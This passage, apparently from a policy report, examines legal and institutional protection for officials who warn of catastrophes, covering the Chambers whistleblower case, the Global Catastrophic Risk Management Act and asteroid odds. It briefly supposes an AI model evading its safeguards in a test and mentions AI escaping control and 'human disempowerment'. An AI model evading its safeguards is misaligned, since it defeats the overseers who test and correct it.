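The case took seven years, mostly because the Board and the courts could not settle which of her statements the law protected. In 2006 the Board upheld her dismissal by two votes to one because it saw her remarks as a policy dispute on which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected that test, explaining that it applied to accusations of gross mismanagement, whereas a defensible budget decision can still endanger the public. The Board ruled against her again in 2009, the court sent the case back in 2010, and in January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate her.

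An employee who makes a protected disclosure has to show only that it contributed to her punishment, which she can do by showing that her superior knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same if she had kept quiet. Chambers won even though three of the six charges stood, including one that she had improperly revealed budget discussions to the reporter. The Board concluded that the department would have taken no action against her without the protected disclosures.

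### Likelihood, timing and severity

In 2008 the Federal Circuit set out three factors that determine which statements the law protects. The likelihood and timing of the harm help determine whether a danger is specific, and the severity of the harm helps determine whether it is substantial. The court wrote that a warning should get no protection if the danger could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and that a warning about harm expected soon has a much stronger claim than one about distant harm. The Merit Systems Protection Board applied these factors to each of Chambers's statements separately.

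| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had risen on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of four | Yes | The harm had already happened and had a stated cause |
| Drug dealers were returning to small parks after officers left to guard monuments | Yes | The harm had already happened |
| Officers on another parkway had to ignore drunk drivers | Yes | The danger to other drivers already existed |
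| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of resulting harm |
| She feared that a visitor or employee would come to harm, or that officers would miss something at a monument | No | Too vague |
| Short staffing would "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a national symbol | No | Too speculative |

The most serious warnings on this list are the unprotected ones. The Washington Post column said taxpayers surely had more interest in the possible loss of the Statue of Liberty than in drunk drivers on one road.

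The court's approach differs greatly from the usual definition of risk as magnitude multiplied by probability, because great severity doesn't make up for low likelihood. Suppose one official discloses a badly lit junction where two people die every year, and another discloses a fault with a one in a thousand chance each year of killing 100,000. The fault would kill 100 people a year on average, fifty times as many as the junction, but the first official would almost certainly be protected and the second might well not be.

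The limit makes sense because, as the court observed, almost any police budget decision could be said to put somebody at risk. If every prediction of disaster were protected, officials who lost an argument about money could make themselves very hard to discipline by forecasting deaths. Chambers also gave no way to check her forecast. The Board accepted that there might be a staffing level below which someone could reasonably predict harm, but she had offered no evidence that the force had reached it.

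Changing "almost surely" to "could" would have made her statement more accurate but not more specific. She needed evidence, such as a staffing standard for each monument and the shortfall against it. Such evidence may not exist for a threat with no precedent.

In an example from a 1978 Senate report that the court quoted, an environmental official who complains in general terms that the agency isn't doing enough gets no protection, but a nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does. A meltdown may be very unlikely in any given year, but the faulty cooling system exists today and an inspector can examine it. An official worried about a remote catastrophe is therefore probably safest disclosing a present defect. A government scientist who revealed that a particular AI model had evaded its safeguards in a test would seem to have a much better claim than one who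 revealed a fear of human extinction.

### Where whistleblower law stops

The law also does little for officials who keep their jobs but lose the chance to speak publicly. Nancy Messonnier was in this position in 2020, when she kept her post at CDC but stopped giving briefings. The administrative judge who first heard Chambers's case decided that Murphy's ban on interviews was not a "personnel action", the kind of punishment the act forbids, and in 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board declined to reopen the question. Chambers's constitutional free speech claim also failed.

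In 2011, the act also did not cover disclosures that employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties. Chambers escaped this exclusion because asking a congressional aide for money was not part of her ordinary work. An official who passed a worrying forecast to her superiors, as her job required, might not have been protected. Institutional cover depends on warning being part of an official's duties, but under the 2011 rule this could weaken her whistleblower protection. Congress has since narrowed the exclusion.

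Using the law can take years of work, even for officials who win. For three years Chambers and her husband worked 18 to 20 hours a day, seven days a week, on building her case and a network of supporters, and her lawyers put her back pay and legal fees at about $2 million. "I've probably lost years of my life as a result of it," she told the Washington Post columnist, though she still thought it had been worth it. McArdle (2011) noted in *Park Police Chief Fired for Talking to Press Is Reinstated* that her success was unusual. Rick Bright, who complained under the same law, got a settlement but did not return to his old post.

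Whistleblower law lowers the penalty for an apparent false alarm (F in the illustration near the start of this report), but it does so years later and mainly for people whose warnings could not be called false alarms because the harm had already begun. It covers only employees and job applicants, so it does not protect elected politicians.

### A duty to list the worst

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to report on threats that could set back human civilisation or end it. Low probability counted against Chambers, but the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the list of threats to include "even those that may have very low likelihood".

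Each report must cover the next thirty years, estimate likelihood and consequences separately where feasible and credible, and explain what prevents better estimates. The Secretary must consult senior representatives of many officials, including the director of the US Geological Survey, whose staff had trouble at Mammoth Lakes. A geologist or virologist who describes an unlikely catastrophe for the report is answering a question that Congress asked, so it would be unreasonable to accuse her of seeking attention.

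The act's examples of catastrophic threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies". It doesn't name AI, but the assessment that the department commissioned from RAND, a research organisation, to meet the act's requirement included AI as one of six threats. In that assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) said that AI could worsen the other threats, destabilise society and possibly lead to "human disempowerment". They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no figure, because they found little evidence or rigorous modelling to base one on.

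Calling a risk "deeply uncertain" is honest, but a minister can take it as a reason to wait or, as David Mathews took "unknown" in 1976, as a reason to act at once. Willis and colleagues reported a range where experts had tried to estimate one. The range for nuclear war this century ran from negligible to more than 80%.

The assessment shows how much a mandate allows people to say. It lists pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one possible way to reduce the risk, an option few serving officials would have wanted to raise at a press conference. A standard notice states that the findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. The notice protected the analysts, who could write freely, and the department, which did not have to endorse what they wrote, but it also left nobody committed to the findings.

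### What happened after the assessment

The first report was due on 23 December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the assessment about ten months later, on 31 October 2024. The act also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, on an earlier version of the bill, describes a national exercise to test the plans.

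Governments find it easier to list risks than to make someone responsible for acting on them. The OECD's *Country case study* of the United States found no office in the Department of Homeland Security responsible for assessing risks across all the bodies that work with it. One official told the OECD that leaders might be reluctant to take on new duties without extra money, "as failure could result in blame". This is an example of Weaver's blame avoidance. An agency head who accepts responsibility for supervolcanoes would be the obvious person to blame after an eruption, and gains nothing if none occurs.

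The same official was more confident about familiar risks, which can be assigned to somebody, than about risks without precedent. Pilot work with RAND on emerging risks had taken three or four years to produce ten papers, too slow for threats expected within five to ten years. Work moved quickly when senior leaders took an interest in a subject. The OECD's example was AI, on which a 2023 White House order had set the department and other agencies to work. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, illustrating how priorities that depend on leaders' attention tend to end when the leadership changes.

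A statute is harder to cancel, but the agency responsible for carrying it out may not survive. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) reported in June that Trump had suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form. A review council delivered its recommendations for reform in May, and bills in Congress ranged from making the agency a cabinet-level department to abolishing it. The duty to report would outlast FEMA because it belongs to the Secretary, but emergency planners who don't know whether they will have jobs next year have little reason to spend time on a threat to civilisation.

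### What asteroids have that other threats lack

Institutional protection works about as well as it can for astronomers who warn about asteroids. NASA has funded searches for dangerous asteroids for decades, and the US Congress has told the agency what share of them to find. An astronomer who announces that an object might hit the earth is doing her job, and hardly anyone suspects her of hoping to profit from the warning.

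The subject also lends itself to this treatment. According to Willis and colleagues, an asteroid about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, strikes roughly once a century. One of about 300 metres could devastate a country and arrives every 100,000 years or so, and one of about 3,000 metres would cause global devastation roughly every ten million years. Over the thirty years that the act covers, the chances of at least one strike are therefore:

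- small: 1 − e^(−30/100) ≈ 26%
- medium: 30 / 100,000 = 0.03%
- large: 30 / 10,000,000 = 0.0003%, or three in a million

These odds come from traces of past impacts and observations of asteroids. The assessment puts the annual chance of a volcanic supereruption at 0.0067%, about 670 times that of a large asteroid strike. Yet a supereruption is harder for an official to discuss, because the geological record is incomplete, monitoring is inadequate, and Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent one. A warning would therefore frighten people without giving them much they could do.

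Astronomers can also count the asteroids they are looking for. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 large asteroids cross the earth's path, and that a search has found 900 and shown that none will hit within thirty years. If the remaining 100 are no more dangerous than average, the chance of a strike falls from three in a million to three in ten million. An official can report that the search is 90% complete, much as John Koskinen's council could track the share of government computers ready for the year 2000. Nobody knows what share of dangerous viruses scientists have found, let alone what share of the ways an AI system might escape control.

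An alarm about a particular asteroid can also be resolved clearly, because further observations narrow down its path until an impact is either ruled out or certain. Astronomers can say in advance that this will happen, which gives the public a published test of the kind that GAO wanted after swine flu. The preparedness paradox would be weaker too. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid off course, anyone with the measurements could calculate where it would otherwise have struck, whereas health officials cannot directly show the pandemic that a vaccine prevented.

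Asteroids are a poor model for AI or the Atlantic circulation, because nobody can count those dangers the way astronomers count asteroids. But the practice of looking continuously and publishing the findings does carry over. People who hear about small findings every year are less likely to take a larger one as a prediction of doom.

### Panels and warning offices

When the odds of a threat can't be calculated, officials usually cite a panel of experts, as Peter Kyle did in Munich with the AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio. Climate ministers can cite the IPCC in the same way. How much this protects them depends on how people see the panel, and the World Health Organization weakened its own protection in 2009 by keeping its advisers' names secret.

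Protecting the speaker also does not guarantee good advice. The show of hands in 1976 gave President Ford excellent cover, but the odds that Sencer's advisers had privately estimated never reached him. A panel serves the public better if someone other than the agency's head chairs it and its members write down their probabilities separately before they talk.

Panels also tend to disband or report on a fixed timetable, while a threat can change in a week. A permanent warning office would fill that gap. Its staff would collect alarms from specialists, ask what evidence would confirm or refute each one, and tell ministers which deserved money. The office would also make both changes that the earlier illustration called for. Its staff would face a smaller penalty for false alarms, because people expect a warning office to warn, and a larger share of the blame for silence, because everybody would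 know whom to ask after a disaster.

But the office would be only as independent as its superiors allowed, as Messonnier's loss of her briefings suggests. Staff who have to justify its budget every year will also be tempted to find something alarming each time. They could limit the harm from too many warnings by publishing a probability with each one and a yearly account of how earlier warnings turned out.

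### The risk of routine paperwork

Sceptics can fairly object that officials soon compile a compulsory list only because they must, and that nobody reads it. American experience partly supports this. The OECD found that Homeland Security had trouble using the results of its risk assessments in policy and budgets. Expert advice on France's mask stock also went unheeded, which suggests that the problem isn't only American.

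A routine, impersonal list of risks helps protect the officials who write it, because hardly anyone will threaten a geologist over one paragraph of a statutory report. An official who later needs to raise the subject in public can also point out that the government has been saying it for years. But the same qualities make the list easy to ignore, so something else has to force a decision.

During the year 2000 work, agencies published their progress every quarter and a congressman graded it. The 2022 act has a weaker mechanism. The U.S. Code requires recommendations for legislation, but the provisions on the report do not oblige anyone to answer them. Requiring a named official to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, would cost very little. The official would also need the freedom to answer "not yet" and say what would change the decision, to avoid the kind of pressure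 that Sencer's memo created.

The timetable is a more basic weakness, because after the first report the Secretary must submit one only every ten years. That is often enough for asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose odds hardly change in a human lifetime. But Willis and colleagues could not say with any confidence how the risk from AI would change over the coming decade, and the next report need not appear until December 2033.
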